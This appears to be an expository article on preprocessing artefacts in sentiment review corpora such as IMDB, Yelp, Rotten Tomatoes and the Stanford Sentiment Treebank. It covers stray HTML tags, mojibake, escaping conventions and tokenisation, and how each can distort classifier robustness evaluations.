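# Preprocessing artefacts in review corpora and their effect on robustness evaluations

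## Review corpora, tokenisers and robustness tests

A preprocessing artefact is a feature of a stored text that comes from collecting, encoding, formatting or tokenising it rather than from its writer. Collections of online reviews, or review corpora, contain many artefacts, such as stray HTML tags. Researchers use these corpora to train and test sentiment classifiers, which are programs that predict whether a review is favourable. They also use them for robustness evaluations, which measure how well a classifier keeps its correct predictions when someone alters the text without changing the correct label. An artefact that can change a prediction can also change the robustness score. Few researchers have measured this effect directly on reviews, so much of the argument for it relies on related tasks and on arithmetic.

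### The corpora

Reviews are convenient for this work because their writers have often already labelled them with stars or a score. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan gave this as a reason for choosing film reviews, which they took from a newsgroup archive on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Before classifying the reviews, they extracted the text from HTML pages, removed the ratings and treated each punctuation mark as a separate item.

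The corpus now known simply as IMDB is later and larger. Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford University released it in 2011. It has 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Reviews that score 4 or less out of 10 are labelled negative, those that score 7 or more are labelled positive, and those in between are excluded. According to the README in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, no film has more than 30 reviews and no film appears in both halves. A classifier therefore gains little by memorising actors' names. Stanford's download page, *Large Movie Review Dataset*, offers the reviews both as raw text and as a "bag of words", a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs, so two experiments on IMDB can start from quite different inputs.

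Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the standard Yelp and Amazon sets in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. The Yelp reviews come from Yelp's 2015 data challenge. The Amazon reviews come from a Stanford archive of nearly 35 million, written over 18 years, and each entry joins the review's title to its body. Both sets have a five-star version and a two-label "polarity" version. Published descriptions of the two-label Yelp set differ. Zhang and colleagues describe one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, whereas Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe four and five as positive. Anyone who rebuilds the set from Yelp's own files should check which rule the labels follow.

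The Rotten Tomatoes corpus is much smaller and its texts are much shorter. For *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) downloaded 10,662 snippets, usually one sentence each, from the Rotten Tomatoes site and gave each snippet the label of its full review, so a neutral or even grudging sentence can carry a positive label. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative snippets.

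Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) turned the same snippets into the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They started from Pang and Lee's lower-case text, recovered the capital letters from the website, and deleted the remaining HTML tags and any sentences not in English. A parser then split the sentences into 215,154 phrases. Three paid annotators rated each phrase on a sliding scale, which the researchers reduced to five labels from very negative to very positive. Robustness work more often uses the two-label version, SST-2. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, includes SST-2 but uses only the labels of whole sentences.

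The table below gives the size and average text length of each corpus. The lengths for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes come from Jin and colleagues, the Amazon length from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016), and the SST length from *SentiWords* (2015).

| Corpus | Labelled texts | Average length in words | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 training, 25,000 test | 215 | Reviewer's score |
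| Yelp polarity | 560,000 training, 38,000 test | 152 | Reviewer's stars |
| Amazon polarity | 3,600,000 training, 400,000 test | 91 | Reviewer's stars |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10,662 in all | 20 | Verdict of the full review |
| SST | 11,855 in all | 20.4 | Three annotators per phrase |

Reported average sentence lengths for SST also differ. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports an average of 17 words for the two-label version, which has 6,920 training, 872 development and 1,821 test sentences. The averages cover different sets of sentences, and the words may also have been counted differently, since tokenisers differ in what they treat as a word.

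### From text to prediction

A classifier takes numbers as input. A program called a tokeniser produces them by cutting the text into units (tokens) and looking up each one's number in a fixed vocabulary.

Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* uses the one-line review "I hate this so much!" as an example. The classifier is a smaller relative of Google's language model BERT, further trained on SST-2. Its tokeniser lowercases the sentence and splits it into six tokens, the five words and the exclamation mark. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, such as 1045 for "i" and 5223 for "hate". Each number selects a vector, a list of values learned in training. The network combines these vectors, layer by layer, into two raw scores, one for each label.

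A standard formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into probabilities. With two labels it reduces to

p(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₋ − s₊)),

where s₋ and s₊ are the raw scores for negative and positive. The predicted label is the one with the higher probability. For this sentence the result is NEGATIVE with a probability of 0.9995, which by the formula means a gap of about 7.5 between the raw scores. Hugging Face's other example, a cheerful sentence about waiting for a course, comes out as POSITIVE with 0.960, a gap of about 3.2. Both labels are right and both probabilities look high, but an edit to the cheerful sentence would need less than half as much force to change the label. It only has to push the gap past zero.

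The vocabulary determines which parts of a text reach the model. Older classifiers used whole words. Zhang and colleagues built their bag-of-words model from the 50,000 most frequent words in the training data. Many word-level systems replace every word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. In a decoded IMDB review from a Naver Cloud tutorial, this token replaces the surname of an actor whose first name is Robert and, a few words later, a different word. The model therefore receives the same input for both. A common word is also lost when a typing error turns it into a string outside the vocabulary.

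BERT and related models split words missing from their vocabulary into subwords, which are units shorter than a word. The cheerful sentence contains the company's name written as one word, and the tokeniser splits it into "hugging" and "face". A slide from a Stanford tutorial shows another tokeniser, which keeps capital letters, splitting "Hugging" into "Hu" and "gging". The name is not lost as the actor's surname was, but the model receives a different sequence of vectors, and its performance depends on whether its training data contained similar sequences.

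Character-level models don't use a word list, but they still have an alphabet. Zhang and colleagues' network recognises 70 characters and encodes any other character, including a blank space, as a vector of zeros.

Models also have an input length limit. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 1,014 characters and ignored any text beyond it. The average Yelp review in the two-label set has 710 characters, so a typical review fits but a long one is cut off. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, counting the two markers, every punctuation mark and every fragment of a split word. The average IMDB review fits within that limit, but a long one does not.

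### Measuring robustness

Accuracy is the percentage of texts that a classifier labels correctly, and it requires only one version of each text. Robustness measures compare the classifier's predictions on each original text and an altered copy that should have the same label. A prediction flip is a change in the predicted label between the two versions, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The attack success rate is the percentage of originally correct predictions that an attack turns into errors.

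Accuracy drop, flip rate and attack success rate can differ a good deal on the same data. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an edit then flips 20 predictions, 15 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, the flip rate is 20%, and the attack success rate is 15 out of 90, or about 17%.

In robustness tests, an attack is a search for an edit that makes the classifier fail. TextFooler, the word-substitution attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's predicted label and its probability. It first ranks the words of the review by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how much the prediction changes. It skips function words such as "the". Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the meaning of the text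 too much according to an automatic similarity measure. If any of the remaining candidates flip the label, it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts from each corpus they used. On IMDB, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. BERT had labelled 909 reviews correctly, and the attack made it mislabel 773 of them, a success rate of 85%. On average, the attack changed 6.1% of the words in a review and queried the model 1,134 times.

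Samadi and Sullivan (2024) tested random noise, which involves no such search, in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*. They made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from every copy. The deletions caused an error in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. Their classifier was a convolutional network, an older design that detects short runs of telling words. Against another convolutional network, TextFooler left no IMDB review correctly labelled after replacing 3.5% of the words, about eight in a review of average length. A similar number of edits therefore did far more damage when TextFooler chose them. The size of the difference is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different networks and reviews, and one deleted words while the other replaced them. Random deletion can also remove the "not" from "not good",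 in which case the model is right to change its label.

Robustness can also be tested by changing the domain, so that a classifier trained on one kind of text has to label another. For example, a model trained on SST might label IMDB reviews, or Yelp reviews, which are not about films. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* uses these three corpora in this way. The test reviews are not altered copies of originals, so evaluators have no flips to count and can only compare accuracies.

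IMDB texts are roughly ten times as long as SST texts, and the two corpora also differ in who assigned the labels and how the text was prepared. Any of these differences might account for a fall in accuracy from SST to IMDB.

### Confounds

A gardener gives a new fertiliser to the tomatoes along the south wall and the old one to those along the north wall. The tomatoes on the south side grow taller, but they also get more sun, so the gardener cannot tell from height alone how much of the difference came from the fertiliser. Sunlight is a confound here, a factor that differs between the conditions being compared and also affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the conditions.

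Comparing two versions of the same review keeps the topic, writer and label fixed, which makes it safer than comparing two corpora, but only if the intended edit is the sole difference. A program that splits a review into words, replaces one and joins the pieces with spaces may also put a space before every comma. The flip count then includes the effect of the changed spacing as well as the changed wording.

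Damage that is present in both the original and the edited copy raises a harder problem, because when a prediction flips, it is unclear how much is due to the edit and how much to the state of the stored text. If the gap between the raw scores for a clean review is 3.2, a substitution that reduces the gap by 2 does not change the label. If leftover formatting in the stored file had already reduced the gap to 1.7, the same substitution would flip the label (assuming, for simplicity, that the two effects add up). A tester would record a successful attack because only the edit changed between the copies, yet the attack would have failed without the formatting.

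## What preprocessing artefacts are and where they occur

Whether a feature of a stored review is a preprocessing artefact depends on its origin. A space before a comma, for example, is an artefact if a tokeniser inserted it but not if the reviewer typed it. The surest test is to compare the stored text with what the reviewer submitted. Researchers seldom have the submitted version, so they usually infer the origin from the corpus's documentation, other copies of the same text, or patterns too regular for human typing.

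### Typos, annotation artefacts, label errors and attacks

Some errors in review corpora come from the reviewers, not from preprocessing. One Rotten Tomatoes sentence refers to "jean-claud van damme or steven segal", which misspells both actors' names. The misspellings appear both in a lower-case copy of the corpus on Hugging Face and in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose makers went back to the website for the text. The critic therefore probably made them, and a program that corrects them would be changing the original review.

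An annotation artefact is a regularity in what people wrote, or in how they labelled it, that predicts the label without the intended reasoning. Suppose writers have to contradict a given sentence, and most of them do it by adding "not". A classifier can then score well by looking for "not" and ignoring the given sentence. This isn't a preprocessing artefact, because the writers typed the word themselves. Stray formatting can also predict a label, for example if someone prepared the positive and negative reviews with different scripts, but it is still a preprocessing artefact because a script produced it.

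In a label error, the label is wrong but the text may be intact. Socher and colleagues give the example of a snippet saying that a film "feels empty and unsatisfying", which Rotten Tomatoes marked as favourable because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. Label errors can be hard to confirm. In a tutorial, Cleanlab, a company that makes software for finding them, trained a small classifier on IMDB and listed 2,588 of the 50,000 reviews as possible errors. In one review labelled positive, the reviewer complains of an "incredibly awful score" and an incomprehensible script. Cleanlab says the label should be negative. But IMDB labels come from the reviewer's own score, and this reviewer, who tells readers to enjoy the film, may have liked it for being bad. The same review contains twelve line-break tags, which are preprocessing artefacts whichever label is right.

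Adversarial edits, the changes that an attack makes as part of a test, can look exactly like artefacts, which were already in the review when the test began. For example, an attack that inserts a space into a word may produce the same string as a faulty tokeniser.

### Hard cases

Some features of a review's text are only partly artefacts. One IMDB review in Hugging Face's copy begins `Pros: Nothing<br /><br />Cons: Everything`. In HTML, `<br />` starts a new line, and two in a row leave a blank line. The reviewer almost certainly put the break between the two headings, so the break is part of the review and only the tags are artefacts.

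Another review in that copy opens with the date on which the writer first saw the film and the verdict "2 out of 10". A rating like this or "8/10" is the reviewer's own text. It may well be an annotation artefact, because a classifier can predict the label from it without using the rest of the review. It would be a preprocessing artefact only if a script had copied it in from the website's separate score field. IMDB's makers kept that field out of the text and, according to the README on Hugging Face, put each score in the name of the review's file, so `200_8.txt` holds a review that gave 8 out of 10.

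A tokeniser can damage an emoticon without deleting any of it. If a reviewer types `:-)` and the tokeniser separates every punctuation mark, the file contains `: - )`. The two spaces are artefacts because the reviewer didn't type them.

An artefact can be the absence of something the reviewer wrote, such as capital letters. One IMDB reviewer objects to close-ups of "EVERY DEATH IN THE MOVIE", using capitals for emphasis. If a program later changes the phrase to lower case, the missing capitals are an artefact, even though the resulting text looks normal.

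Asterisks in swear words are harder to classify as original text or preprocessing artefacts. Socher and colleagues kept words such as "a**holes" as they found them on the website. A critic, an editor or the website's software could have added the asterisks, and the stored text doesn't show which. In one treebank copy on Hugging Face, each asterisk in a similar expression also has a backslash in front of it, which comes from the treebank's file format.

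### IMDB

The `<br />` tags are the best-known artefact in IMDB. They appear in both Hugging Face's copy and the copy that Cleanlab downloaded through TensorFlow. Most likely, the collectors took the reviews from web pages and kept the markup for line breaks, and both copies inherited it. Neither the original README nor the dataset card, or description page, for Hugging Face's copy mentions the tags. The card's sample review, `Goodbye world2\n`, is plainly a placeholder.

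The rows in Hugging Face's copy do keep their capitals and ordinary spacing, and characters such as the accented letters in "Masculin, féminin" and the pound sign in "£1" are correct.

Careless cleaning can create a new artefact. Cleanlab's script replaces each tag with a space and then deletes the punctuation. If it deleted the punctuation first, `done.<br /><br />The` would become `donebr br The`, with two extra letters on "done" and a new word, "br".

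No one appears to have published a count of the IMDB reviews that contain these tags. Three of the first five reviews in Hugging Face's copy show a tag in their opening lines, but these rows are not a random sample because the file begins with a long run of negative reviews, many of them about the same few films.

### Yelp and Amazon

The Yelp files store each review as a field in a comma-separated file, a plain-text table with one record per line. A line break inside a review could be mistaken for the end of a record, and a quotation mark for the end of a field. To avoid this, the files replace each line break with a backslash followed by the letter n, and each quotation mark inside a review with two, according to Hugging Face's description of the five-star set and TensorFlow's description of the two-label set.

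Doubling quotation marks is a standard convention for comma-separated (CSV) files, and an ordinary CSV parser turns each pair back into one mark. The doubled marks remain only if someone splits the file by hand or uses the wrong settings. But the convention has no rule for `\n`, so an ordinary parser leaves the backslash and the n in the review.

Hugging Face's sample review, a complaint about a used tyre, also contains a defect that the description omits. The page prints part of it as

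```
give me a new tire \\"this time\\". \\nI will never go back
```

This is Python notation, in which two backslashes stand for one. The stored review therefore has a single backslash before each quotation mark around "this time", and another before the n. A plausible cause is that an earlier file format, such as JSON, put backslashes before quotation marks and nobody removed them before making the comma-separated file. The same sample also shows a single backslash in `Flynn\'s`, but Python adds that one when it displays the apostrophe, so it is not in the stored review. Counting artefacts from a printed example therefore requires separating the stored characters from those that the display adds.

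Zhang and colleagues prepared the Amazon files alongside the Yelp ones and in the same comma-separated form. The Amazon files therefore likely also contain escaped line breaks and doubled quotation marks, but this is an inference from the format, which can't show how many reviews are affected. No published frequency seems to exist for either corpus.

### Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford treebank

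Pang and Lee wrote in their 2005 README, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Movie Review Data*, that all the snippets are in lower case. The punctuation has also changed. In the copy with the misspelt actors, Tolkien's name appears as "j . r . r . tolkien", with a space on both sides of every full stop. Socher and colleagues list three problems with these files: missing capitals, text already split at spaces, and remnants of HTML.

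When the researchers rebuilt the text from the web pages, they converted HTML codes such as `&#8217;`, which stands for a curly apostrophe, into the characters themselves. They also supplied quotation marks that the website's excerpts had cut off, as in a snippet with a closing mark after "Red Dragon" but no opening one. Some of their changes are, strictly speaking, new artefacts. The critics wrote no full stop after three one-word snippets, but the researchers added one to each because their parser needed it.

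The parser also required its own way of splitting text. Potts (2022), who helped make the treebank, notes in a course notebook that its sentences now differ significantly from most standard English. He runs one through a de-tokeniser, a program that turns split text back into ordinary writing. The lines below show part of that sentence in the Rotten Tomatoes corpus, in the treebank and after de-tokenising.

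```
Rotten Tomatoes:  century's new " conan " and that he's going
Treebank:         Century 's new `` Conan '' and that he 's going
De-tokenised:     Century's new "Conan" and that he's going
```

Splitting on spaces gives the complete sentence 34 words in the Rotten Tomatoes version, 36 in the treebank and 30 after de-tokenising, even though the critic's wording is the same in all three.

Writing quotation marks as pairs of backquotes and apostrophes is a convention of the Penn Treebank, an older collection of parsed English. Its format uses round brackets to mark sentence structure, so brackets in the text are replaced with `-LRB-` for a left round bracket and `-RRB-` for a right one. One treebank row begins `-LRB- Taymor -RRB- utilizes the idea`. The format also puts a backslash before a slash, so "director/co-writer" becomes `director\/co-writer`. The Stanford NLP Group's documentation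 for its conversion program, *ReadSentimentDataset*, lists a component for Penn Treebank escaping among the program's inputs.

Mojibake is garbled text that results from decoding bytes with the wrong character encoding, the rule for storing characters as bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, stores "é" as two bytes, written C3 A9 in hexadecimal. The older Latin-1 encoding uses one byte for every character. A program that reads the two bytes as Latin-1 therefore decodes them as two characters, "Ã" and "©", and "clichés" becomes "clichÃ©s". If the program then saves the text as UTF-8, it stores each wrong character as two bytes, so the original "é" becomes C3 83 C2 A9.

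Hugging Face's program for loading the treebank repairs this damage. It replaces the bytes C3 83 C2 with C3, which leaves C3 A9, the correct bytes for "é". A second replacement fixes characters whose first byte is C2, such as the pound sign. The program also turns `-LRB-` and `-RRB-` back into brackets. It then looks up the repaired sentence in a separate list of phrases to find its label. The lookup works only if that list has the correct characters, so two files in the same Stanford download evidently store some of the same sentences differently.

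In the treebank copy with the extra backslashes, the accented letters are missing. The film title *Y tu mamá también* appears as "Y Tu Mam Tambi n" and an actor's surname as "Garc a Bernal". The copy's README is empty, so the step that removed them is unknown, but a program could have replaced every non-ASCII character with a space. "Garc a" alone doesn't show which letter is missing.

Splitting snippets into sentences introduced another kind of error. Socher and colleagues removed 57 snippets in other languages and kept 10,605, which produced 11,855 trees because some snippets contained several sentences. One critic wrote that a film's ending has a "What was it all for?" feeling to it, but that the trip there is a great deal of fun. In the copy with the missing letters, this sentence is split into two rows after the question mark inside the quotation. The first row is labelled negative and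 the second, which begins with "feeling to it", is labelled positive, although together they express one qualified opinion.

The researchers excluded 57 snippets, but nobody seems to have published a count of the treebank sentences that contain mojibake or bracket codes, or that are wrongly divided.

### AG News

AG News consists of news items in four categories rather than reviews, and Zhang and colleagues used it alongside Yelp and Amazon. It is a useful comparison because it contains remnants of a different HTML feature. Browsers display the code `&#39;` as an apostrophe, but AG News has strings such as `#39;` where an apostrophe should be. Some step probably removed the ampersand without first converting the code, leaving an ordinary string of characters. Unlike a `<br />` tag, which stands between sentences, this remnant usually falls inside or next to a word, as in `company#39;s`.

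### Why copies of one corpus differ

Versions of a corpus with the same name can contain different text. Researchers convert a corpus for their own software, which removes some artefacts and adds others, then publish the result under the same name or a similar one.

SST-2 is the clearest case. The treebank it comes from has capital letters, but the *GLUE* version, as shown on Hugging Face, is in lower case. It keeps the treebank's spacing, so "don't" appears as `do n't`, and it also keeps the accent in "clichés". An ordinary web table hides the space at the end of every phrase, but another copy on Hugging Face shows it by printing each string between quotation marks.

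The contents differ as well. Although *GLUE* is meant to use only whole sentences, its training file also contains fragments such as "of saucy" and "a doa". The treebank's makers created these fragments when they divided the critics' reviews. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training examples, almost ten times the 6,920 in the sentence-only version. The development and test sets are the same size in both. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2* shows that torchtext also downloads the *GLUE* file. A researcher who reports training on "SST-2" could therefore mean either set.

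Hugging Face's treebank loader repairs brackets and accented letters in its ordinary sentence field, but not in the separate token field or the version in Penn Treebank format. Two people who use the loader with different settings can therefore get a bracket in one experiment and `-LRB-` in the other.

Programming mistakes can also change a copy. *Movie Review Data* includes the script its publisher used to convert the Rotten Tomatoes files from Latin-1 to UTF-8 and split them into training and test sets. As printed, the script reads the positive and negative files correctly but then fills the negative class with the positive snippets. If the published files came from this version, every positive snippet appears twice, once with each label, and the negative snippets are missing. A classifier that always gives the same label to the same text would score 50% on the complete set. The script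 also writes no header row, which would explain an error message on the copy's Hugging Face page, where the software has read the first review in each file as a column name.

Dataset cards don't always show exactly what a copy contains. The card for Hugging Face's main Rotten Tomatoes copy describes its texts as "processed sentences" without specifying the processing. The sample on the card has capital letters and ordinary spacing, unlike the lower-case snippets that Pang and Lee released. Checking the data itself is more reliable than relying on the sample.

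Some researchers also distribute test reviews, already split into words, with their attack code. This is convenient for word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler, which need a list of words to work through. But the sample then differs from the original corpus even before the attack changes anything. If a paper names only "IMDB" as its test data, readers can't tell whether the classifier received the reviews as originally released or a pre-split sample.

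The table below lists the artefacts by corpus. An artefact is "reversible" if the intended characters can be recovered from the stored text alone.

| Corpus | Artefact | Cause | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | `<br />` tags | Web markup left in the text, probably at collection | Yes, by restoring the line breaks |
| Yelp | `\n` in place of a line break | Format with one record per line | Usually; a reviewer could have typed the same characters |
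| Yelp | Doubled quotation marks | Convention for comma-separated files | Yes, with an ordinary reading program |
| Yelp | Backslash before a quotation mark | Probably an earlier file format | Usually |
| Amazon | `\n` and doubled quotation marks, inferred from the shared format | Same as Yelp | Same as Yelp |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Lower case | Pang and Lee's preparation | No; the capitals survive in the source web pages |
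| Rotten Tomatoes | Spaces around punctuation | Tokenising | Mostly |
| Stanford treebank | `-LRB-`, `-RRB-`, `\/` and `\*` | Penn Treebank format | Yes |
| Stanford treebank | Mojibake | UTF-8 text read as Latin-1 and saved again | Yes, if all the bytes survive |
| Stanford treebank, one copy | Missing accented letters | Unknown | No |
| Stanford treebank | Sentences cut in the wrong place | Automatic sentence division | Only if both parts are present and in order; the joined text needs a new label |
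| SST-2, *GLUE* version | Lower case | Later conversion of the treebank text | No |
| SST-2, *GLUE* version | Split contractions and final spaces | Treebank tokenising and later formatting | Mostly |
| AG News | `#39;` in place of an apostrophe | Probably removal of the ampersand from an HTML code | Usually |

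## How artefacts alter a model's input and its prediction

An artefact can affect a prediction only if it changes the tokens that reach the model, and some artefacts don't. BERT's tokeniser always separates punctuation from words, so "film ," and "film," give the same two tokens. The lower-case version of BERT also ignores capital letters, so the capitals missing from Rotten Tomatoes don't affect it. Other tokenisers keep such details. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many modern tokenisers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front. A stray space may therefore change one model's input but not another's.

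An artefact that reaches the model can split words into unfamiliar pieces or turn them into unknown tokens, take up input space that the review text needed, make the test reviews look different from the training reviews, or serve as a cue to the label. A single `<br />` tag can have more than one of these effects at once.

### Different subwords and unknown tokens

A Turkish phrase from Altıntaş and colleagues shows how little damage it takes to change the tokens. "Gün sayısı" means "day count". If the space slips one letter to the right, the phrase becomes "güns ayısı", and the tokeniser of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, produces four tokens:

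```
gün   ##s   ay   ##ısı
```

The two hash signs mark a piece that continues the word before it. The tokeniser first splits the text at the space, which gives "güns" and "ayısı". Its vocabulary contains neither, so it takes the longest piece it can find at the start of "güns", which is "gün", and then looks up the remainder, "s". It handles "ayısı" in the same way. The word for "day" stays whole, but the word for "count" becomes "ay", which on its own means "moon" or "month", plus an ending. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.2 breaks up the word for "day" as well, producing `gü`, `ns`, `ay` and `ısı`. The misplaced space keeps all the letters in order but changes the vectors the network starts from.

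Judging by the tokenisers' rules, the artefacts in review corpora should have similar effects. BERT's tokeniser splits "don't" into `don`, `'` and `t`, but the treebank's `do n't` into `do`, `n`, `'` and `t`. In AG News, "company's" would take three tokens, while the damaged `company#39;s` takes five, one of which is the number 39. ByT5, which treats each byte as a token, needs two tokens for "é" and four for its garbled form "Ã©".

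Changing a review's tokens doesn't necessarily change its predicted label, and some predictions flip more easily than others (λmax, the largest Fisher eigenvalue, is one measure of this). The effect also depends on training, since a classifier trained on thousands of sentences containing `do n't` has had many examples from which to learn what it means.

Word-level models face the worse problem of unknown tokens. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, measured the effect on SST-2 with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. They trained it on cleaned sentences, without punctuation or capitals, and tested it on raw ones. When they built the vocabulary from the cleaned text, anything the cleaning had removed could become an unknown token at test time, and accuracy fell by 5.0 points,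 from 76.34% to 71.30%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when they built the vocabulary from the raw text, so that those items kept their own vectors.

The contrast became much larger when they also removed common words such as "of" and "the" from the training text. With the vocabulary built from cleaned text, more than half of the tokens in the raw sentences were unknown, and accuracy fell from 72.62% to 51.73%, about chance level. With the larger vocabulary, accuracy fell only from 74.49% to 74.06%, so the extra words did almost no harm as long as the model could tell them apart. These figures come from a network whose word vectors stayed fixed during training. When training could adjust the vectors, the larger drop shrank from about 21 points to 12.

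### Damaged text and unusual tokens in pretrained models

Subword models avoid most unknown tokens, but changes within words still reduced the accuracy of early ones. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, changed the letter case of randomly chosen words in sentences from the Stanford treebank. The accuracy of a large BERT model that distinguishes capitals fell from 92.2% to 76.7% with these changes, and to 62.0% with common misspellings. Moradi and Samwald describe a task with five labels, but 92.2% is close to what BERT usually scores on this corpus with two, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

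More recent work separates the effect of unusual tokens from the effect of damaged text. A tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, the word "cat" might normally be one token, but `c` followed by `at` spells the same word. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) fed such alternative splits to three language models trained to follow instructions, without changing the text itself. Some splits were random, and others made every character a separate token. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model retained across 20 benchmarks.

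| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 62.0% |

In general, the finer the splits, the worse the models performed. Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama single words in unusual splits and asked it to repeat each one. It repeated 92.0% of them correctly. But when they showed it pairs containing one misspelt word and one correctly spelt word in an unusual split, it identified the misspelt word 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

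A preprocessing artefact instead changes the text, which the tokeniser then splits by its normal rules. This can be worse for the model because information may be missing. No way of splitting "Garc a" brings back the lost letter. It can also be better, because some artefacts are common in training data. Web pages are full of `<br />` tags, so a model trained on web text probably had many examples of the tokens for that tag, but few if any of `c` and `at` for "cat". A model could therefore do better or worse on a damaged review than the percentages in the table suggest.

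Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report a worse result from the same kind of test. They trained a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words, such as how many times a letter occurs. Its accuracy was 94.0% with normal tokens and 29.8 points lower with random splits. When they searched for the most damaging split of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1%.

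Much of the difference from *Broken Tokens?* probably comes from the task and the model. How a word divides into tokens matters much more for questions about its letters than for questions about its meaning. Steger and colleagues also tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with ten solved examples and no further training. Random splits lowered its score by 13.6 points on the letter questions, but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six sets of general questions. Sentiment depends mainly on meaning, so the smaller drops are likely the better guide to reviews. Training on random splits also protected the smaller model. With one method, it scored 96.2% on normal tokens and only 0.6 points lower on random ones.

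*TokSuite* comes closer to the problem of artefacts, because its test questions contain real damage to the text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with about one billion parameters each, using the same design, data sources and number of training steps but a different tokeniser for each model. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions and on versions that native speakers had altered by hand. Their measure is the relative drop,

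(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions,

so a fall from 80% to 68% counts as 0.15. That was also the average drop for English questions with noise such as typing errors, misplaced spaces and scanning errors. Depending on the tokeniser, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.19.

The largest drop, 0.53 on average, came from unusual characters, such as letters inside circles. One model lost only 0.11 because its tokeniser, taken from the model XGLM, first converts such characters to ordinary letters, which removed most of the damage before the text reached the network. The same conversion would not repair mojibake, because "Ã" and "©" are legitimate characters that it leaves unchanged. Increasing model size didn't help much either. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the average drop over all types of alteration was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion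 parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion.

None of these three studies tested sentiment classification, so they don't give a flip rate for IMDB or Yelp. Their results still make it likely that recent models handle most light damage to a review and that the choice of tokeniser affects how well they do so.

### Review text lost to the length limit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, which leaves 510 for the text. A `<br />` tag uses at least four of these, because the tokeniser separates `<`, `/` and `>` from the letters. One IMDB review that Cleanlab flagged contains twelve such tags, so markup takes up at least 48 tokens.

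Suppose a review has 490 tokens of text and the same twelve tags, which bring it to 538 tokens. A program that keeps only the first 510 tokens would keep the whole review without the tags, but with them it cuts off the last 28. That is roughly a sentence or two, and the last sentence of a review often gives the verdict. If the reviewer spends most of the text on a film's faults but ends by recommending it, the classifier may receive the faults without the recommendation.

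Only reviews near or above the limit can lose text in this way, and the average IMDB review is well below it. A review with 800 tokens of text loses its ending even without tags, but twelve tags near the beginning would make it lose another 48 tokens of text.

Other artefacts take up less room. An escaped line break in the Yelp files adds only one character, so 20 of them would push 20 characters of a long review, or about four words, out of the input to Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's character-level network. Mojibake breaks words into more pieces, so in a long review it can alter one word and help push out another.

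These calculations show only how much text a model can lose. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the lost text would have changed the label. Models with longer input limits also lose less text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which would hold almost any review along with its markup.

### Training and test text in different formats

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular task, adjusts it to text in one format. If the test reviews come from another copy of the corpus, the model may receive token sequences that were absent from the fine-tuning data. A classifier trained on reviews with `<br />` tags may do worse on reviews without them, even though the test copy is cleaner.

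Miyajiwala and colleagues tested this mismatch with a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters from lower-case ones. They used four datasets, including SST-2 and TREC, which contains short questions labelled with one of six answer types, such as a person, a place or a number. Their basic cleaning expanded contractions, deleted every character that was not a letter or digit, deleted single letters, collapsed repeated spaces and lower-cased the text. The raw text kept its capitals and punctuation, with spaces around the punctuation. They fine-tuned BERT on each format and tested each resulting model on both.

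| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on TREC | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned text | Cleaned text | 96.16% | 90.62% |
| Cleaned text | Raw text | 86.44% | 90.73% |
| Raw text | Raw text | 97.24% | 91.11% |
| Raw text | Cleaned text | 93.00% | 90.01% |

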